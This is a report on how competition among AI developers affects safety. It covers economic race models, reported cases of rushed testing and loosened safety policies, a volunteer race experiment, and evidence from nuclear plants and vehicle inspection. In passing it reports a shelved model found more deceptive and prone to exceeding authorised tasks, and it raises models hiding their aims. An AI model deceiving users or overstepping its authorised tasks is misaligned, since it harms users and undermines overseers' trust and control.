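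### Mergers, budgets and public projects

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the chance of doom once AGI arrives if the field is below the critical size, but raises it if the field is above that size. A limit on total computing power could therefore backfire if only two or three firms are racing, because they might cut back on safety as well as speed. Lifland prefers a narrower cap that would apply only to computing power used for AI research.

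Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. This supports consolidation, but not necessarily a monopoly. In the small example with shared costs, merging five developers into two lowers the risk from 29% to 20%. Merging those two would lower it further, by an amount that depends on how patient the remaining developer is.

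A firm might also reduce the risk by credibly promising to go slowly. Suppose one of the two developers in the example commits to spending 10% on speed instead of 20%. Its rival's best response is to cut its share to about 15%, and the risk of disaster falls from 20% to 13%. The slower developer wins less often, but its expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22, because a disaster is less likely. The rival gains much more. The promise has to be credible because the slower developer could do even better by breaking it.

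A cautious public project could work in the same way, and UChicago Harris reports that the researchers see merit in one. Its effect could depend heavily on where it gets its resources. If it replaces one of the two developers in the example and spends 10% of its budget on speed, the risk again falls to 13%. If it joins them as a third developer with a new budget, the private developers respond to the extra rival by raising the share they spend on speed from 20% to 22%, and the overall risk stays at about 20%. To get the full benefit, a government might have to take over some of the industry's chips and staff as well as build its own laboratory.

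### Restraint without a merger

A fixed pool of computing power is a reasonable assumption for a year or two, while chips are scarce. Over longer periods, investors can pay for more data centres, and a new company may add to the total. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) therefore assumes that each developer keeps its own computing power when others enter. Gan's model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable.

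In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. It doesn't rise with a fifth developer because four already spend as much as the model allows. The 75% is based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not on evidence. Gan set the strength of the competition so that three developers would spend half their computing power on research, as the scenario assumes. The comparisons between cases are therefore more informative than the probabilities themselves.

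Under a common rule that maximises the three developers' joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the risk falls from 75% to 6%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to about 4%. This rule is close to a pause, since the developers use only 0.06% of their computing power for capability research in the 75% case. If the rule may delay AI by no more than a year, the risk falls only to 47%. So if the 75% figure is right, the year or two Amodei hopes for would probably not be enough.

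Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about restraint by one company. If one of the three companies adopts the 0.06% limit alone, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of computing power. The risk falls to 57%, but this drop is only about a quarter of what a rule binding every company would achieve. Under other assumptions about the prize, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

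Companies might still keep to a common pace without a law if they can watch one another and respond. Most of the earlier models don't allow this, because each developer chooses only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. In this model, safety research advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, and danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. Slowing to the pace of safety research is therefore risk-free.

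In the simplest version, the yearly risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Suppose also that a year at top speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 15%. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains 0.5 × (20% − 15%), or 2.5%, in extra profit growth a year. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 0.5 × 20%, or 10%. The result depends on where the yearly risk of disaster lies:

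- Below 2.5%, the firms race, and no lasting slowdown is stable.
- Between 2.5% and 10%, they may either race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 10%, slowing down together is stable and permanent racing is not.

The two firms in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. So both would still race at a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, even though that risk would be appalling for everyone else.

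Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can develop a model privately for months can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that an agreement in the middle range can then fail unless the delay in noticing is short, and they suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it. This is consistent with the finding that information can make a close race more dangerous, because evaluators could confirm that each company was keeping to the agreed pace without telling its rivals exactly how capable its models were.

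### Does safety have to cost speed?

In most of these models, spending money or time on safety slows development. Testing often does have this effect, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development also gives researchers less time to study AI at each level of capability before the next one arrives. A large safety budget can't fully make up for the lost time.

Some safety work also makes a product better, though. A coding assistant that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Suppose that in the small example, where a developer gains only if it wins safely, each dollar spent on safety also raises its chance of winning by a fifth as much as a dollar spent on speed. The risk then falls from 33% to 17% with two developers and from 44% to 31% with five. Competition is much less harmful if customers reward safety, but customers are more likely to notice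 an unreliable assistant than one that is hiding its aims.

Better safety methods can also lead developers to take more risks. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power each developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, but the developers also raise their research from 50% to 75%. Stafford and colleagues find that a modest improvement in safety can increase the total risk, because states then use a dangerous version of a technology that they would otherwise have avoided.

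### How much the first to finish wins

The value of finishing first may matter more than the number of competitors. Suppose that in the small example each developer's chance of winning is proportional to *xᵃ*, so a larger *a* makes a lead more decisive. If developers benefit only from a safe win, the equilibrium is *x* = *a*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + *a*(*n* − 1)). Two developers then accept a 50% risk when *a* = 2, while five accept only 29% when *a* = ½. In Gan's model, halving the advantage of arriving early lowers the risk with three developers from 75% to 49%, slightly below the figure for two developers.

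So far, AI has not been a winner-take-all race, and OpenAI's early lead didn't last. But recursive self-improvement could make a short lead much more valuable. That would strengthen the case for reducing the number of developers and for the limit Amodei proposes.

Rules that make winning less valuable could have some of the same effect as a merger. Gan considers the extreme case where every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. Nobody can get ahead, so in the model all developers slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. Releasing the weights of a finished model has much less effect, because it doesn't reveal how the developer is building the next one.

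Competition can also make companies wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose between releasing AI now and testing it first. If their systems are likely to share the same faults, each firm may prefer to let the other go first and learn from what happens. Strong advantages to releasing first instead push the firms towards a race to the bottom. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm, so it fits ordinary accidents better than loss of control.

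### What a lone developer would do

In the small example, a lone developer was completely safe because it lost nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that the value of a safe win falls by 5% for each year of delay. Suppose also that a developer spending its whole budget on speed would finish in one year on average, and that one spending a share *x* would take 1/*x* years. A lone developer then chooses an 18% risk of failure, compared with 35% for two developers and 45% for five. Competition still raises the risk, but a lone developer is far from safe. If political pressure made the lone developer discount the future at 50% a year, it would accept a 37% risk, slightly more than two competitors that discount at 5%.

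The example also assumes that a monopolist is as competent as its rivals would have been. If management mistakes made about one in five of its otherwise safe systems unsafe, the patient monopolist's overall risk would rise from 18% to 35%, erasing its advantage over two developers.

Even a patient and competent company may care too little about harm to other people. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist's interests match society's when the harm that falls on others, divided by the harm the company has to pay for, equals the benefit to consumers divided by the company's profit. Suppose a safe system would bring the company $10 billion and its customers another $20 billion, while a failure would do $300 billion of damage. The two ratios match if the company has to pay for $100 billion of the damage. If it could learn nothing by testing first, the company would then release the system only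 if the chance of failure was below about 9%, which is also the right limit for society. If it had to pay for only $30 billion, it would accept a risk of up to 25%.

A regulator could try to close this gap by imposing stricter liability or deciding on releases itself. Liability has limits, since a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Gan's common rule has a related weakness, because it maximises what the developers stand to gain and leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

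The models also treat a safe victory as a success almost regardless of who wins. Enmity measures how much a developer dislikes a rival's victory, but when there is only one developer, there is no rival whose loss could count. If that developer built a perfectly obedient AI and used it to seize power, this would count as the best possible result in the small example.

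## How competition has affected AI developers

It is harder to find out how competition has affected real AI developers than to work out how it would affect the idealized developers in a mathematical model, because nobody can rerun the past few years with a single developer. A company may hurry because it fears a rival, but it may also hurry because it has a better training method or impatient investors, and a monopolist could have those too.

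If a company brings a release forward days after a rival's launch and cites the rival as its reason, competition is probably the cause. A general acceleration across the field is much less useful as evidence because it could have many causes.

### The pace of progress

The research organisation METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which raises annual growth from about 3.3-fold to tenfold. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, although METR has changed its tasks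 since then. Most of the tasks involve software.

These figures don't establish a cause. METR's older trend is slight evidence against the view that rivalry sets the pace, because it stayed smooth from 2019 to 2025 even though ChatGPT started a commercial contest at the end of 2022. But the growth in computing costs that Korinek and Vipra describe made keeping to the trend far more expensive. Companies may have paid those costs only because their rivals did, in which case progress might have slowed without competition.

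Spending on AI is still growing, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that it will exceed $7 trillion over the next five years. Mills argues that to profit from this spending, the leading developers will have to outpace their competitors, including those offering cheaper open-weight models. A monopolist that had spent as much would also want to recover its investment.

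The main alternative explanation for the recent acceleration is that AI systems now do much of the research. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to study this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or three times that rate would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, everything else, such as more chips, more staff and any extra effort prompted by rivals, caused only about a fifth of it.

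Rivalry could still matter indirectly, since a company that fears its competitors has more reason to automate its research quickly. But a monopolist could automate its research too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Merging the leading developers might therefore do little to return research to its old pace unless the merger came with a rule about automated research.

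Training methods may explain some of the change too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. These subjects suit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, because computers can check the answers. Progress may be slower on work that is harder to check.

### Releases that a rival brought forward

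Google's response to ChatGPT is much better evidence. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2022 but let only a limited number of people try it. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, told employees that the company faced more risk to its reputation than a start-up and had to be more conservative. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and Google's managers soon declared a "code red". In January 2023, the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and speed up its ethics reviews.

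Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6. Bloomberg later reported that one employee had called Bard worse than useless and asked the company not to launch it, and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard unready. The manager said senior leaders had considered the risks and approved a limited, experimental launch.

This is close to a natural experiment, because Google had much the same technology before and after and changed its policy within weeks of a rival's release. Google also learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted a chatbot, which may explain some of the hurry. Before then, Google dominated its market and held back a risky product, as supporters of a single developer would predict, but it did so partly to protect its reputation and a very profitable search business. That motive might not make a company cautious about a dangerous model that it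 used only in private.

The New York Times reported that OpenAI had also been hurrying because its executives feared another company would release a chatbot first, and that staff prepared ChatGPT from an existing model in about two weeks. According to TIME, Anthropic had its own chatbot by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, but one began a few months later.

The American response to the Chinese developer DeepSeek is harder to interpret. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and a week later the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Sam Altman wrote that having a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Chief executives rarely say so openly that a rival has changed their company's release dates. But OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, came out on January 31, about when the company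 had said in December to expect it.

DeepSeek's effect on budgets is even less clear. Microsoft had announced $80 billion in data-centre spending before DeepSeek released its R1 model. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, the day after the release, so they must have planned it earlier.

In December 2025 OpenAI declared a code red of its own, after Google released Gemini 3. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later that month but moved the date up because of competition. The model came out on December 11. Cases like this are good evidence that rivals affect release dates, but this release moved by weeks at most. Such cases can't show how many years earlier or later the same capabilities would have arrived with only one developer.

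### Less time for testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to get ahead of Google, and that safety staff worked extremely long days to finish their tests in time. The Washington Post reported that the testing period was about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Among the reported cases of rushed testing, this one probably shows the effect of competition most clearly, because the deadline depended on the date of a competitor's event.

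The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with later models, and its sources blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

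In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gives a technical reason for changing how it tests. It says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needs automated tests to keep up. Automation may well make a week of testing more productive. But it helps most with dangers that somebody has already thought to test for, and the GPT-4 tester's complaint was about dangers that took time to find. The technical reason also doesn't explain why OpenAI releases improvements so quickly, and competition is probably part of the answer.

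### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

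The stated reason is that a rival's release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, blocking the same request in ChatGPT protects fewer people. This is reasonable, but it gives the least careful developer a lot of influence over OpenAI's safeguards. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and a careless company released a system scoring 20, OpenAI could in principle lower its own score to 21, as long as it judged the added risk to be small. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and others.

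When OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether the safeguards for any new model are sufficient, they consider, among other things, the existing risk from other companies' models. This provision is less noticed than the one on formally reducing safeguards, but it may matter more often. The conditions on confirming, announcing and staying ahead apply to a formal reduction, not to this routine judgement.

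Anthropic has also weakened its safety commitments in several steps. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A footnote to the October 2024 version allowed weaker safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the general commitment to pause. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

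Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, cites a "collective action problem" as the reason for weakening the company's earlier promise. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped development while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it weakened the promise in anticipation of what rivals might do.

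Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with competition when it announced the change. It said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could carry out some of the planned security measures. A monopolist would have faced the same problems with testing and security.

Some commitments to delay "highly capable" models remain, but they depend on competitors. These are roughly models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

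| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| A close competitor is careless, or Anthropic can't tell | No firm commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

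Anthropic's policy describes how the company would act with and without close rivals, which is the closest substitute for the missing comparison with a single developer. The policy would require Anthropic to wait for a convincing safety argument if it were alone at the frontier, but not if it were in a close race with a careless competitor. The threshold may not be far off, since it includes a doubling of the rate of progress due largely to automated research, if further acceleration seems likely. METR's estimate for October is close to that. However, these are promises rather than actions, and Anthropic has already shown that it can change them.

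Some changes that loosened the policy were not responses to rivals. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It said the few employees who could steal a model didn't significantly affect the dangers in question. This argument may have been convenient with a launch approaching, but Anthropic didn't link the change to a competitor.

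Competition also limits what outsiders can learn about AI developers. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions may help slow the race, but they prevent the public from checking METR's reasoning. A single developer would have less need for commercial secrecy, although it could still refuse to publish because of foreign spies.

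### Caution despite competition

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It shelved the release in September because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

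OpenAI held back a model because it failed a safety test, even though the company was in a close race. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that no competitor can wait, but the case wasn't a demanding test of that idea. An assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. OpenAI had a replacement ready within about two months, and nobody knows whether it would have waited a year. The decision also came just after Altman had publicly agreed that progress should be slower, when a careless release would have been especially embarrassing.

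Anthropic went further on November 30, when it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Mills had described how companies preparing to sell shares to the public face pressure to keep offering better models. Anthropic announced its pause eleven days after its shares began trading. It may have been able to do so because its Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of every other public model on Raschka's index that week, and a leader can sustain a pause more easily than a company that is losing customers.

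The spread of safety frameworks is the main example of competition apparently encouraging caution. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, with frameworks that Anthropic describes as broadly similar. Anthropic also says that some companies have added filters like its own to guard against biological weapons.

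The timing is consistent with imitation, but governments and outside researchers were also pressing developers to publish safety policies, and a single developer could have faced the same pressure. The British government asked leading developers to publish their policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting policies like Anthropic's. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before a summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies promised to produce one. Laws now apply some of this pressure. OpenAI has published a separate governance framework to explain how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union.

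Weaker rules can spread in the same way. Anthropic's footnote about careless rivals came six months before OpenAI's clause. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI copied the footnote, but the evidence that it copied the original framework is not much stronger.

Amodei nevertheless thinks Anthropic can improve the whole industry through a "Race to the Top", which he illustrates with his story about job candidates. He says the phrase doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

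Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. His larger objection is still that a leading company speeds up everyone else, and he thinks a company could set a good example from second place.

The industry's history partly supports this objection. In 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that probably nobody could stop the development of AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. In 2021, several OpenAI researchers who had left partly over safety concerns founded Anthropic. Both companies were meant partly as safer alternatives, but they also added competition. This history doesn't show whether Google would have been careful without these competitors, and both companies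 have done safety research that might not exist otherwise.

### A race between volunteers

Experiments can avoid some of these difficulties because researchers control the rules. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play the role of companies developing a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who competed in pairs.

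In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe opponent, it earned 2.4 points rather than 1, and against an Unsafe opponent, 2 rather than 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games averaged nine rounds. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

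Unsafe choices had a cost for the winner. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round game, the rules imply these expected payoffs for one player:

| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
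|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, the opponent never | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe would do terribly. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against a consistently Safe opponent could win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. When the smallest lead wins everything, players are strongly tempted to take risks, even when recklessness is very harmful to them.

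Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered their main prediction, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. They had also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured separately, to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't. They added the 10% group later.

The result in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they hadn't committed to testing. Such patterns are more likely to be due to chance. The clearest pattern was that, for a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

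The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about a third higher for each step further behind, after adjusting for the player's first move. The *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship, was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Without that adjustment, it was 0.113. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead choosing Unsafe more often. The paper's title therefore makes a stronger claim than the data justify.

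The experiment also can't isolate the effect of competition, because every player had a competitor. Researchers would need to compare them with people who developed the technology alone, with the same risks and a similar reward for finishing. Reckless players also endangered no one else, whereas the worst AI accidents could harm everybody. Still, the finding that people respond to Unsafe play with Unsafe play fits the reasons OpenAI and Anthropic give for their clauses about rivals. The finding would be more convincing if a new, preregistered experiment replicated it.

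### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Role-play can include more of the real world, such as governments, treaties and espionage. In Intelligence Rising, participants play the leaders of countries and AI companies as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years.

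They report that races between players tended to destabilise the simulated world, and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these were not always robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These patterns give some support both to people who want rivals to agree on a common pace and to people who doubt such an agreement would last.

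The organisers did not set up the 43 games as an experiment. They had no matching set of games with only one developer, and they based their conclusions on what facilitators noticed. The designers also had to decide how quickly AI would advance, how many resources safety work would take and how likely a disaster would be. If the rules make neglecting safety dangerous, players who race will have more disasters, whether or not that would happen in reality.

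The players' behaviour is more informative than the game's outcomes, since nobody told them to race or sign treaties. But they had no shareholders, their careers were not at stake, and they knew the game would end in a few hours. Some may have raced because it was more fun, and others may have cooperated because they had come to a workshop about the dangers of AI.

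## What monopoly and competition did to safety in other industries

No country has had a regulated AI monopoly, and games and experiments can only imitate a single developer. Predictions about how safe such a monopoly would be therefore have to rely on theory or on industries that have had monopolies. Economists have far more data on some of those industries than anyone has on AI.

How well findings from other industries apply to AI depends partly on who suffers when something goes wrong, since a firm has more reason to protect its own customers than to protect strangers. It also depends on whether accidents are frequent and small enough for people to learn from them, and whether the regulator understands the technology well enough to judge a firm's precautions.

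### Nuclear plants that lost their monopoly

In the early 1990s, most American nuclear plants belonged to utilities with a local monopoly. Regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs, so customers paid much of the cost of any shutdown. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that had to accept the market price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

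*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold with how it changed at the ones they kept, and attributed only the difference to the sales. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) reports declines in fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction). The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

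Hausman's explanation is that shutdowns became expensive for the owners. Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, puts the profit from one more hour of operation at about $120,000. At that rate, a fault that closed a reactor for 30 days would cost its owner about $86 million before repairs. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that operating performance rose by 10%, mostly because outages became shorter. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) replicated the gain in output. Because the reactors ran for more hours, they had more opportunities to go wrong, so even an unchanged number of incidents would have been a good result.

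The improvement in safety is less certain than the improvement in output. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on initiating events. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Neither side found that competition made the plants more dangerous, though a statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a small harm.

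None of this research can measure the risk of a catastrophe, because catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a reactor melts down once in 10,000 years of operation on average. Fifty reactors running for ten years would have about a 5% chance of at least one meltdown. If competition doubled the danger, the chance would be about 10%, and the most likely outcome would still be no meltdowns. Hausman assumes that small incidents and disasters tend to rise and fall together, which is reasonable for reactors but harder to assume for AI, because a model that makes fewer everyday mistakes could still be hiding its aims.

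The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supervised both groups of plants and could shut any of them down. Hausman thinks the result might not hold under weaker supervision, because liability limits mean a company would pay only part of the cost of a catastrophe. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers some further evidence that supervision matters. Reactors that went through a longer review before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, even after adjustment for many other differences between them. This is a correlation, but it gives some support to longer regulatory reviews of new AI models.

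Competition can also increase just as supervision weakens. A study for the NRC used interviews and earlier research to examine deregulation in American aviation and railways and in Britain's electricity industry. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, competitive pressure led some companies to invest more in maintenance. But railways and British electricity companies cut so many jobs that people worried about fatigue and overtime. Meanwhile, the NRC had lost about 20% of its staff and budget in seven years.

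France, where one national company runs all the nuclear plants, is a closer parallel to a single AI developer than America, whose many utilities were never a single monopoly. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) describes a 1993 comparison that found French plants more reliable than American ones. The comparison's explanation was France's standard designs and national monopoly, which made it easier to pass on lessons from one plant to another. The positions later reversed, and from 2009 to 2018 American plants were available 92% of the time and French plants only 73%.

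That reversal isn't clear evidence against monopoly. Benson studied nearly all the world's nuclear plants and found that opening electricity markets coincided with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but small gains or none elsewhere. Deregulation in the United States also put more reactors in the hands of a few large companies, so some of the gain may have come from consolidation. Reliability is also different from safety, since a cautious operator may shut a plant down more often.

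Standard designs can spread faults as well as lessons. In late 2021, the French operator EDF found cracks in safety pipes at one reactor. By spring, it had about a dozen of its 56 reactors offline to look for similar cracks or repair them. Critics of a single AI system fear this kind of correlated failure. But EDF found the fault, stopped the reactors and fixed the pipes without an accident, which is what supporters of a regulated monopoly hope for.

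The American evidence applies best to AI if a safety failure would take a developer's most profitable model off the market. The power Amodei proposed in November to block models could have that effect. But the NRC was supervising a technology that had changed slowly for decades, while an AI regulator would have to judge new models every few months. Hausman also warns that the owner of a plant about to close may skip repairs, because there are few future profits to protect. An AI developer running out of money might behave the same way.

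### Garages that compete to pass cars

Competition had a very different effect on businesses that checked other people's safety. New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages, dealers and petrol stations to do the testing. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year, and the garage may also lose repair work worth far more than the test.

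Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed about 28 million car tests at 11,423 sites from 2007 to 2010. They counted each site's competitors within 0.2 miles and adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the neighbourhood and the year. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. This effect is small, but because only 7% of cars failed, it means that roughly one in every 80 cars that would have failed passed instead.

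Busy areas might have had higher pass rates for innocent reasons, such as better mechanics. Bennett and colleagues therefore checked whether the effect was larger where cheating was easier or more profitable:

| Cars or garages | Change in pass rate for each extra competitor nearby |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996–2000, whose tests are easier to manipulate | +0.25 percentage points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
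| Garages that had been testing for more than a year | +0.07 percentage points |
| New garages | +0.29 percentage points |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 percentage points |
| Luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages | no significant change |

Sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when there were more other testing sites nearby. Better mechanics are unlikely to explain all of this, though Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove causation, because garages choose where to open.

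They estimate that at least 39,000 more cars would have failed if no garage had had a competitor within two blocks. The first competitor probably matters about three times as much as the average one, and leniency seems to keep increasing up to about the sixth. But nearby competition can't be the whole problem. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail pass fraudulently, many more than nearby rivals can account for in these figures. Even a garage with no competitor within two blocks has a reason to be lenient, because it wants its customers to return and they can drive further to another garage.

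Sweden heavily regulated its market for roadworthiness tests and designed it to reduce the temptation to break the rules. *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) studied 22.5 million of these tests from 2010 to 2015 and found that inspection stations in highly competitive areas were still more lenient. The study used statistical methods meant to account for the fact that stations don't choose their locations at random. Something similar seems to happen in finance, where companies that issue bonds pay for their own credit ratings. Bennett and colleagues cite a study that found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

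These findings apply quite directly to companies that audit AI developers. A developer wants approval while the public bears much of the risk, just as a driver wants to pass an emissions test while everyone else breathes the fumes. An AI auditor might be under even more pressure than a garage, because a garage has many customers and can survive losing one, but an auditor might have only three or four large clients.

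A regulator can also check a garage more easily than an AI auditor. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. An undercover inspector can bring in a car with a known fault and see whether it passes. Researchers can plant a flaw in an AI model and see whether an auditor finds it, but nobody knows how closely planted flaws resemble the ones that would matter most.

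### Banks with something to lose

Banking resembles AI in that a failure can hurt many people who never dealt with the firm. Governments insure deposits, so depositors have little reason to leave a reckless bank. The bank's owners can keep the profits if a risky investment succeeds, while the insurance fund covers part of the losses if it fails.

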